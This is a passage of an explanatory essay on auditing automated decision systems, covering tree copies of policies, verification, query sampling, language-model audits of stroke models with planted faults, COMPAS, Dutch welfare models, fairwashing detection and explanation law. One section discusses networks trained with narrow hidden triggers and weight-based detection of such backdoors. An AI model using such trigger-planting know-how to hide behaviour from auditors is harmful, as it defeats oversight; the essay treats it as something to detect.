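| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably explains the poor results for the walker and the half-cheetah. They suggest that the lunar lander tree did better than its original because it was simpler and generalised better, but for an auditor the difference in performance still makes it a poor copy.

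Their best pruning method counts how often each part of the tree is used and removes the least used parts. It then reruns the tree and keeps the change only if the return stays above a set minimum. In a version of lunar lander with continuous controls, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average return fell from 237 to 206. A larger tree with 116 leaves averaged only 138, and individual landings varied widely at every size. The cart-pole tree kept its performance when pruned to six leaves.

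Pruning branches by how often they are used is risky in an audit, because a branch that shows a rare fault, like the lender's refusals of recent arrivals, would be among the first removed. Ringer and Tokic record every cut, so an auditor could read the removed branches as well as the final tree. They did not test whether people understand the smaller trees better.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds small trees with guaranteed performance. The software needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. It calculates the best achievable result, V, and builds a tree whose result from the starting situation is within ε of V. In one example, a robot has to cross a hillside grid to a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. An exact tree for the best controller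 has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result reduces it to 21. With ε = 0.001, which allows the chance of success to fall by up to a tenth of a percentage point, five nodes are enough. With this tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down.

Like VIPER's weights, this guarantee concerns results and gives little information about how closely the tree follows the original controller. With ε = 0.01, nearly half of the test problems needed only a single-node tree, which prescribes the same action in every situation. Such a tree shows that the other decisions hardly matter to the problem, but it would be a poor record of what a controller in use does. The software's guarantee also doesn't extend to a neural network trained for the same task.

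### Proving things about the original

Software can also check the original network without a copy. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish checks on a single step from checks on a whole run. A single-step check determines whether any input in a given region leads to a given unsafe action. For example, it could establish that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never drives forward, even if its sensor readings are off by up to a stated amount. This kind of check needs no model of the surroundings.

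Verifying that a network will never take an unsafe action is NP-hard in general. Many tools therefore calculate conservative bounds on the network's output, and sometimes cannot determine whether it is safe. Others estimate the probability of an unsafe action, which is faster but does not rule one out.

Safety at every step doesn't guarantee safety over a whole run, because small errors can accumulate until no action can prevent a failure. A check on whole runs has to account for how the environment responds to each action, and it becomes less precise or takes more computation as the run gets longer. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' comparison of tools cover more than one step.

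In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) check whole runs of the original policy when the environment is small enough to list its situations. They query the policy for its action in the starting situation, add every situation that action could lead to, and repeat for each new situation until no more appear. A standard program, Storm, then calculates the exact probability that the policy ever reaches an unsafe situation.

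This part of their method needs only query access to the policy but full knowledge of the environment. It works for policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. A recurrent policy would qualify only if its running summary counted as part of the situation, which could make the list of situations far too long. An auditor of a collections policy would also have to supply the probability that each kind of customer pays after a call, a letter or no contact. The bank can only estimate these probabilities, and an error in them would make the calculated risk wrong even though the program had used the policy's real choices.

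## Can an auditor find faults by queries alone?

Proving something about every case takes a system's weights or a complete model of its environment. An auditor who has neither can only submit cases and look for wrong outputs. If a fault affects a share p of all cases, the probability that n random queries all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.5% of loan applicants, an auditor who submits 200 random applications has about a 37% chance of including no affected applicant (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The auditor needs about 600 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one. For any rare fault that affects a fraction p of applicants, the number needed for that 95% chance is roughly 3/p.

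The auditor also has to recognise the fault. In the earlier example, a lender wrongly declined every recent arrival, 3% of its applicants. About 100 random applications would very probably include a recent arrival, but the auditor would see only an ordinary refusal. To see that it was wrong, the auditor would need to compare it with another decision, such as an approval for an otherwise identical applicant who arrived years ago.

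### Choosing where to look

Random sampling wastes queries when faults cluster. Suppose the fault that affects 0.5% of applicants occurs only among people who opened their first account in the past year, and they make up 5% of applicants. It then affects 10% of that group, so 29 queries from the group give a 95% chance of including an affected applicant. An auditor who suspects this group but isn't sure could draw half the queries from it and half from other applicants, and would need about 58 in total for the same 95% chance. If the fault lies outside the group, this plan needs about 1,140 queries, nearly twice as many as random sampling.

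Uneven sampling distorts the estimate of how common a fault is. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each result by the case's natural frequency divided by its frequency in the audit. If the suspected group makes up 5% of natural cases but 50% of the audit, each query from that group gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If 10 of 100 queries in the group reveal the fault and 100 queries elsewhere reveal no faults, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.1/200 = 0.5%.

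*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models on benchmarks where they rarely fail. It found that the remaining failures cluster, and uses early failures to decide where to sample next. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) fits a surrogate model to guide the search, and aims to need only hundreds of queries where other methods need thousands.

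An auditor who already knows what to measure can save many queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a system ranks cases from one group of people than from another. Its method fits two surrogates that both match the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest, then queries the cases on which they disagree most. For a hate-speech detector with a planted gap, this method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling within groups. The auditor has to name the groups in advance and know the correct label of every comment, so the method measures a suspected fault but doesn't search for unknown ones.

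### A blinded test on stroke models

A language model can also choose the queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models trained with records from the International Stroke Trial, a study of 19,435 patients. The models use 25 facts recorded when a patient entered the trial to predict either whether the patient will die within six months or whether the patient will be dead or dependent at six months.

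For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of separate curves for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs), a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network. They kept these eight models clean and made three faulty copies of each, for a total of 32. Every faulty copy contained one planted fault, which changed the model's log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)) for a predicted risk r. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a risk of 50% into 27%. The faults were of three kinds:

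- The model predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. The fault subtracted 1 from the log-odds of 6% to 13% of patients.
- An established risk factor worked backwards. If drowsiness had raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowered them by 0.8.
- The log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

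The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run calculations and get a model's log-odds for any patients it invented, but it could not see the model's weights or any patient records. Its instructions were the same for clean and faulty models of a given kind and outcome. It had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, all in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run and kept the tool's error messages from revealing the planted fault. They later checked the auditor's calls and found no attempt to look inside the tool. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times.

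| Audited models | R² of the language model's surrogates | R² of an analyst's surrogates | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 22.5 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 4.1 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 11.8 |

R² here measures fidelity to the audited model. The language model's surrogates matched the audited model more closely than the analyst's did, but they were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, and few clinicians would learn much from a formula of that length. Liu and Yang did not compare surrogates of equal length, so the extra terms may account for much of the difference in R².

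The language model found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each audited model always gave the same result, so it found the fault in 23 of 24 models (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). It missed the smallest reversal, in which a disorder of spatial perception lowered the log-odds by about 0.29 when it should have raised them by that much.

One fault it found was that a boosted tree model predicted lower risk for patients if they were unconscious, which affected only 1% of patients. A random sample of 100 patients would miss such a fault 37% of the time, but the auditor could invent any patient and compare the predictions for that patient conscious and unconscious. How rare a fault is among real patients hardly matters if the fault depends on a single input that the auditor can set. This fault was also very large, changing the log-odds by 3.85 on average.

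The auditor had other advantages that a bank's customer or a regulator might lack. A run took a median of only 12 calls to the tool, but each call could include a large batch of invented patients. The tool also returned log-odds, so the auditor could detect a shift even when it was too small to change a decision. An auditor who sees only "approved" or "declined" would need many more queries to detect the same shift.

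Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to do the audit, and it found all 24 faults. They knew the three kinds of fault when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas the language model had to rely on its own medical knowledge. An auditor who knows what kind of fault to look for may therefore not need a language model.

### Real steps and false leads

The language model also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Liu and Yang's program checked each report against the audited model. For a reported step, it compared the average output just below and just above the cut. For a subgroup, it fitted a formula without interactions to the audited model's outputs and measured how far the subgroup departed from it. In both cases, the effect had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds to pass the check. If the report said a risk factor worked backwards, the factor's average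 effect had to be negative.

Of 1,089 checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed. The researchers had expected at most 10% to fail, and afterwards they sorted the failures to see what had gone wrong.

| Reported problem | Checkable reports | Passed | Real on average but too small | True for at least 5% of patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
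| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. The outputs of boosted trees and explainable boosting machines change in steps, so an auditor who asks for steps will get a long list. The program could not find the reported problem in the model for 164 reports, 15% of the checkable ones.

Reports of a wrong direction were much less reliable than reports of steps. The program found fewer than half of them, and at least 21 of the 22 that passed described the planted reversals. Almost none of the other claims that an established risk factor worked backwards were true on average.

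An auditor who reads only the first item on each list to save time could be misled, because they don't know beforehand whether a real system has a fault. The planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, but the language model also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. On clean models, the first item passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 the program could not find it in the model.

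### Why most surprises did not hold in later patients

The lists of unexpected relationships were meant to show whether an audit could reveal something new about stroke. Liu and Yang had trained the models on patients who joined the trial up to March 1995 and tested the relationships on those who joined later. They counted a relationship as holding if, after they adjusted for the other inputs, it had the stated direction in the later patients and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

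Only 68 of the 601 unexpected relationships from the clean models (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs with random directions.

The likely explanation is that the models had learned noise and the language model described it accurately. All eight clean models ranked later patients about equally well, and the neural networks and trees did slightly worse than the logistic regressions, so any extra patterns in the flexible models did not improve their predictions. The request for surprises also excluded the well-known risk factors, which are the relationships most likely to be true. All 17 established relationships that Liu and Yang tested held. Some of the failures may be real effects that were too weak for the later data to confirm.

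An initial check against the training data left 103 relationships, of which 34 (33%) held. A simple statistical scan of the training data did about as well after the same check (30%) and had already found most of the language model's successes. The language model's estimates of which relationships would hold were only weakly informative.

A relationship that fails in later patients may still matter in an audit, because the model continues to use it.

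### What the weights added

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks. The mean R² of its surrogates was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Two networks are weak evidence, but Liu and Yang's earlier paper, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), compares the two kinds of access more thoroughly.

That study simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights. Most of the networks contained a planted relationship involving invented laboratory values, so medical knowledge could not help the auditor. When GPT-6 Astra had the weights but could not run calculations, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. It was unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights, where it recovered an interaction between two inputs in only one of three runs.

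With a calculation tool, it recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, including 12 in which it could only query the network. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. Where Liu and Yang tried both kinds of access on the same networks, the surrogates' R² was the same to two decimal places.

Another network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients. With the tool, GPT-6 Astra found this subgroup in all six runs, three of them without access to the weights, by comparing the network with a formula with no interaction terms. The comparison showed that the network predicted unusually low risks for these women, but it did not show that the records were wrong.

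The weights probably added so little because the auditor could already get the network's output for any input. These networks have at most 20 inputs and produce smooth outputs, so a few thousand well-chosen queries can approximate them closely. Without a calculation tool, a language model has to write out the multiplications as text. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes reading weights this way as local arithmetic combined with prior expectations. Repairing a network requires its weights, but repair was the language model's weakest task in Liu and Yang's study.

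In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) independently compared auditing a network from its weights with auditing it by queries. They trained small networks to screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules, then planted faults such as a missing rule or a shifted dose threshold. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, found all 15 faults of these two kinds from the weights, without any tools. With at most 150 queries and no weights, it found the fault in all five such networks it was given. Querying took two to three minutes per network, and reading the weights took up to tens of minutes.

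Both approaches did badly on a narrow hidden trigger. The faulty networks were trained to accept requests with a missing body structure if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. About 0.25% of requests spread evenly over the input ranges meet both conditions, so 150 random queries have about a 31% chance of including at least one. Choosing queries deliberately helps little when nothing suggests that 212 is special. Each approach found the trigger in one of three networks, but in different networks.

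Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) point out in *Weight Oracles* that queries may never reveal a hidden behaviour unless the auditor knows the input that triggers it. This is the main argument for reading a model's weights. They trained a language model to recognise signs of such behaviour in the weights, but they tested it only on toy networks, and it raised many false alarms on clean ones.

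It was also hard to tell from the weights that a healthy network had no faults. In Nusrat and Nusrat's tests, the language model cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. A program that compared each network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests separated every faulty network from the healthy ones, taking under a second for all 21 networks. However, few real systems have a complete written standard to test against.

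### Faults nobody announced

Liu and Yang didn't tell the language model that faults had been planted, but they did name the three kinds of problem it should report, so their results don't show what it would find without that description. Naming the kind of fault makes the search much smaller. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,350 groups defined by the presence of one to three features, and a program can test all of them quickly. Allowing up to six features raises the number to 60,459, and many of these groups are so rare that random queries would almost never include a member.

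Nusrat and Nusrat's trial networks suggest that an auditor can easily miss an unannounced fault. The language model correctly reported the planted fault in all four networks, but it did not report an accidental one. Of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure, this accidental fault sent about a quarter to automated planning. The model worked from the weights, but an auditor using only queries could also stop after finding one obvious fault.

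The stroke test has other limits. It used one language model and one public data set, which may have been in the language model's training data. Each faulty model contained a single fault, usually a large one, and the only fault the language model missed was small. The study is a preprint, and it tested single models with named inputs, not a chain with overrides and purchased scores.

### Proposing a fault, then checking it

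Liu and Yang recommend having a language model propose faults and a program check each one before a person reads it. For the loan pipeline, an auditor could work as follows.

1. The language model states each suspected fault as a condition, a direction and a size. For example, it might report that the system is 20 percentage points more likely to decline applicants whose oldest account is less than a year old than its treatment of their other features would suggest.
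2. A program creates new applications that meet the condition, runs them through the whole pipeline and compares the result with a threshold fixed in advance.
3. The program ranks the confirmed reports by the size of the effect and the share of real applicants affected, so that hundreds of tiny steps don't hide a serious problem.
4. A person decides whether each confirmed behaviour is wrong, using repayment records, the bank's policy or the law.

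The second step should test the cases that the report describes. Liu and Yang's program checked average behaviour, so it rejected 79 reports that were true for a substantial minority of patients. Nusrat and Nusrat instead drew new requests from each reported region. Of 49 claims, they confirmed 37, classed 8 as partly right and found 4 false. An auditor can check faults suggested by a method such as SHAP in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend querying a model directly about a defined task.

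The program can check only for faults that someone proposes. To look for other faults, the auditor can return to random sampling and have a reviewer examine 600 ordinary applications. If the reviewer finds no wrong decisions, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that errors the reviewer would recognise affect at most about 0.5% of applicants.

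## What have the methods shown about systems in public and commercial use?

In the stroke test, the auditor could invent any patient and immediately get the model's output. Auditors of systems in real use have seldom been able to do this. Outside researchers who studied COMPAS worked from scores it had already produced. Journalists in Rotterdam obtained an entire fraud model but no record of who had committed fraud.

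| System | What the auditors had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Broward County | Past scores, public criminal records, new arrests | The formula, many of the questionnaire answers, a way to send queries |
| Lending Club's loan ratings | Past ratings, loan records, defaults | The model, a way to send queries |
| Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model | The model, its code, the inputs from its training data | Which people had committed fraud |
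| Amsterdam's welfare model | Code, documentation, the city's counts of right and wrong flags by group | Individual records |

### One model for the score, another for the outcome

A surrogate model fitted to past scores can show how the scores vary with age or sex, but not whether they should. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) adds a second model for comparison.

1. The auditor puts the scores on the same scale as the outcomes, because some companies stretch or compress parts of their scale.
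2. The auditor fits a readable model, the mimic, to the scores.
3. Using the same people and features, the auditor fits a second model of the same type to what happened, such as a new arrest or a default.
4. The auditor subtracts one model from the other, feature by feature, and calculates a confidence interval for each difference.

The last step requires models that can be subtracted from each other, so Tan and colleagues used models that sum one curve per feature plus terms for pairs of features, much like the explainable boosting machines in the stroke test. If the mimic's curve for a feature is higher than the outcome model's, the system seems to assign more risk to that feature than the outcomes justify.

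The method was first tested on systems whose inputs were known. A published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. The second test used a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data set had 16 features, of which the police said they used eight. The mimic gave almost no weight to the other eight, including race and sex, although these features helped the outcome model predict shootings.

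With COMPAS, the number of prior offences had a similar effect in the mimic and the outcome model. But the mimic assigned more risk to Black defendants and to women than the outcomes justified, and less to white defendants and to men.

But the mimic copied COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. Training on only 1,000 people raised the error to just 2.1, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause. Tan and colleagues suspected missing features and devised a test for them. If a system uses a feature that the auditor lacks, and that feature also helps predict outcomes, the mimic and the outcome model should make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three systems.

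A correlation that small shows that something is missing, but not how much it matters. It still weakens the finding about race, because the mimic may have used race as a substitute for questionnaire answers it did not have. The check on the Chicago score doesn't remove this doubt, because in that case the mimic had all the features the police said they used.

Evidence that doesn't depend on a surrogate also supports the finding about sex. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared men and women with the same label and found that 47.5% of women labeled high risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men. A judge who interpreted the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk. The developer, Northpointe, offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

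In the outcome model for Lending Club, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than in later years. The effect was much smaller in the mimic. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its ratings, though they could not test this.

### What COMPAS depends on

ProPublica's regression found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high COMPAS score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, dispute what this shows about COMPAS, objecting that the regression assumes a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published table uses three age bands, with cuts at 25 and 45, but the objection largely holds because the bands are so wide that an 18-year-old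 and a 24-year-old count as the same age.

Rudin and colleagues started from Northpointe's documentation instead of a surrogate. The documentation describes the raw score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as criminal history. If that is right, people with no earlier arrests and the lowest value on every subscale should have the lowest possible scores for their age, and those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, the line bent, with the general score falling by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, 0.032 per year from 33 to 50 and 0.021 per year after that. The documentation therefore seems to be wrong or misleading about age, unless the data contain no lowest-risk people at many ages. Rudin and colleagues could not rule this out because they had none of the answers for two of the subscales.

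They then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Adding race barely reduced the error, so they hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

Average error is an insensitive test of this, as it was for the lender that declined every recent arrival. In their linear model, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562. If half the defendants were Black, a constant difference of about 0.2 points between them and everyone else would produce that reduction. For a defendant under 33, a difference of nearly four years in age has the same effect as 0.2 points.

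Such a difference need not come from race itself. According to ProPublica, the 137 questions behind COMPAS do not include race. They do ask about work and education, and Rudin and colleagues expected those answers to correlate closely with race. The dispute is therefore about substitutes for race, and the available data cannot settle it because nobody outside the company had the answers to these and some other questions.

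Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Calculating these error rates requires no assumption about the COMPAS formula, but the rates don't reveal the formula. Rudin and colleagues show that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by this measure, because Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger.

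Comparing scores with the documentation also revealed possible errors in individual cases. One man had the lowest possible score despite a record that included cocaine trafficking and felony battery. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so a long record should not produce the lowest score. Rudin and colleagues think someone probably entered his data incorrectly or left them out, but they could not check.

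### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model was a boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 315 inputs. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 a year. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the magazine WIRED. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they obtained the model and its code through public records requests. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included them, without names or fraud labels, in the source code of a page of charts.

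Because the journalists had the model, they could use counterfactual edits. To test the effect of sex, they made two copies of all the records, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and compared the scores. They also compared the real men and women in the data. The two comparisons measure different things, as the interventional and observational versions of Shapley values do, and their results differed.

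- Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but almost 0.02 higher when only sex changed. Other differences between men and women had hidden part of the effect.
- Parents were over-represented among the highest scores by a factor of 1.7. Changing only parenthood reduced this to 1.09, so most of the gap came from inputs that tend to go with having children.
- Changing all the inputs about Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made people 2.2 times as likely to be flagged.

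The journalists also changed many inputs at once. Records edited to describe a migrant mother were more than five times as likely to be flagged as records edited to describe a single Dutch man. The journalists had built these profiles from traits they already knew raised or lowered the score, so the ratio is an extreme case. Some edited records may describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a recipient over 60 with a young child.

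The documents and training data gave a reason to distrust age, the model's most important input. The model gave younger people higher scores, but its training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. The city had also written a script to test the model for bias but confirmed that it never used the script.

None of this shows whether the model was wrong about women or young people more often than about others, because the city withheld the fraud labels. Even the labels might not have settled the question, because some came from anonymous tips and from investigations of chosen groups, so they partly reflect whom the city had decided to investigate. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had paused the model in 2021, after external auditors found, according to WIRED,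 that some of the data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

### A readable model in Amsterdam

The model Amsterdam designed to screen welfare applications needed no surrogate to explain it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnicity. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

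The first version wrongly flagged past applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. The city gave some training examples more weight and others less, and the gap nearly disappeared. It then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time, Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The city shelved the project that November.

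Anyone could have read the corrected model's curves before the pilot, and the curves did not change during it. The new bias depended on who applied and which applications contained mistakes, so the curves did not show it, and finding it required outcome data from the pilot.

The outcome data also suggest different biases depending on the standard of fairness used. Among people who did not need investigating, the first version flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants and 26% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch did not need investigating, which suggests bias against the Dutch.

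### Who controls the explanation

An audited organisation can influence what an explanation of its system shows. Amsterdam's audit relied on the city to report its own results honestly. Lighthouse Reports found no sign of dishonesty, and the totals largely matched internal reports, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a limited audit can leave open. They suppose that an auditor checks B people from a known data set, and that the system in use agrees with the audited one on those people but may treat everyone else differently. They measure unfairness by the difference between two groups' approval rates. In the worst case, this gap can be wider than the audited one by at least

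(N − B) / s

Here s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people refused in the favoured group plus the number approved in the other. Reversing any of these decisions would widen the gap.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the audited system approves 300 in the first and 250 in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points. N is 450, the 200 rejections in the first group plus the 250 approvals in the second. After 100 well-chosen checks, the gap in the system in use could still be 70 points wider than in the audited system. The auditor would have to check all 450 decisions to rule out any widening.

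The bound assumes that the company can freely choose every unchecked decision. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers, the gap could widen less. Random sampling is still useful when the auditor knows that the audited system is the one in use, since a few hundred cases can then estimate the gap well. An auditor who doesn't know this needs evidence from another source.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect cases with known right answers and require the system to be reasonably accurate on them as well as fair. A bank regulator, for example, could use repayment records from another lender. If the system's answers show equal treatment but contain many more errors than an honest company's system should make, the regulator has grounds to investigate. The cases must stay secret, because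 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check offers no protection if the company knows them. The auditor also has to permit enough errors for an honest company with a mediocre system to pass, which gives a dishonest company more room to manipulate its answers.

The auditor can also compare the audit answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the decision letters that applicants received. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show that this works even if the two sources match imperfectly. If the matching is right with probability p, an honest system produces mismatches at a rate of 1 − p. If a share γ of the audit answers differs from the real decisions, the rate becomes

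γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

In a test on US census data, names predicted people's sex correctly 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, 127 comparisons would produce about 7 mismatches on average if the system's answers were unaltered, and about 19 if 10% were altered. The method detected altered answers 70% of the time with 127 comparisons in a total of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate the accuracy of the name-based predictions without relying on the company's data, because too low an estimate would make altered answers look like ordinary prediction errors.

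### What the law asks for

People affected by a decision cannot run these checks and depend on the explanation they get. An attribution list comes closest to what US credit law requires. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants who are refused credit are entitled to the specific principal reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The regulation's official commentary lets lenders pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. For a points table, this gives the same ranking as interventional attribution with the chosen average as its baseline. The lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so the proof that attribution scores can be wrong about direction matters less here.

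The list has to come from the component that refused the applicant. Under the commentary, a lender must disclose any single factor that causes an automatic refusal. So if the override in the loan example declines an applicant, the bank would have to name the fraud score. That might not be specific enough, and the bank would need the fraud firm's help to say more.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that EU data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the scoring firm claims that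 the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

A counterfactual edit shows how different data would have changed the result, which an attribution list does not. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who noticed an error in his COMPAS form after he had been refused parole, but could not show that it had affected his score. Northpointe could have told him whether it had by running the corrected form.

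Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An attribution list might supply some of those elements, but it does not show the system's role. Switching off a component and rerunning the case, as Chaughule and colleagues did, would give better evidence of that role.

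The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for others. It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, a lender could argue that applicants cannot rely on it before December 2027.

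## What becomes of these methods when the system is a large language model?

An auditor can still use attribution, surrogates and rules on a large language model, but first has to decide what counts as an input and what counts as an output. A credit application has a fixed list of fields, so an auditor can change one of them and a lender can name it in a refusal. A language model's prompt, however, can contain almost any text. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats.

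### Scores for pieces of a prompt

For attribution, the output is usually the probability of a response that the model has already given. The inputs are pieces of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents. The simplest score for piece cᵢ compares the probability of the response R with and without it:

sᵢ = log p(R | all pieces) − log p(R | all pieces except cᵢ)

If removing a sentence reduces the probability of the response from 0.20 to 0.05, the sentence scores log 4, or about 1.39.

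For a prompt with 20 pieces, leave-one-out scores take 21 runs of the model, while exact Shapley values take about a million. Even estimating Shapley values takes many runs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) applied a version of SHAP designed to use fewer model calls to language models that judged loans, and still needed about 440 calls per applicant.

ContextCite (2024) works like LIME. It removes random sets of pieces of the context and fits a linear formula that uses the remaining pieces to predict the log-odds of the response. Each piece's weight in that formula is its score (*Tokengeist*, 2026). *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) points out that ContextCite needs the model's output probabilities, so an auditor who sees only the text of the replies cannot use it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few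 model calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once.

Another problem is that most language models choose each token partly at random. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that some of the conditions that define Shapley values can then fail. For example, a sentence with no effect can get a non-zero score because the model happened to reply differently in two runs. Averaging over many replies reduces this error but multiplies the computation required.

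Removing text can also change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "not" turns "she has not missed a payment" into "she has missed a payment", so the score measures the effect of a false statement. Deleting the sentence that introduces an applicant leaves every later "she" without a referent. Removing whole documents is safer than removing words, but the scores are less specific. An auditor could instead replace a sentence with "payment history not available", but that wording is a baseline, and a different one could give a different score.

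### Which document did the answer come from?

Many systems retrieve documents and add them to the prompt, as the money-laundering pipeline did with its regulations. Suppose two retrieved reports both give a company's revenue as $4 million. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score close to zero. The figure may also have been in the training data, in which case the model could give it without either report.

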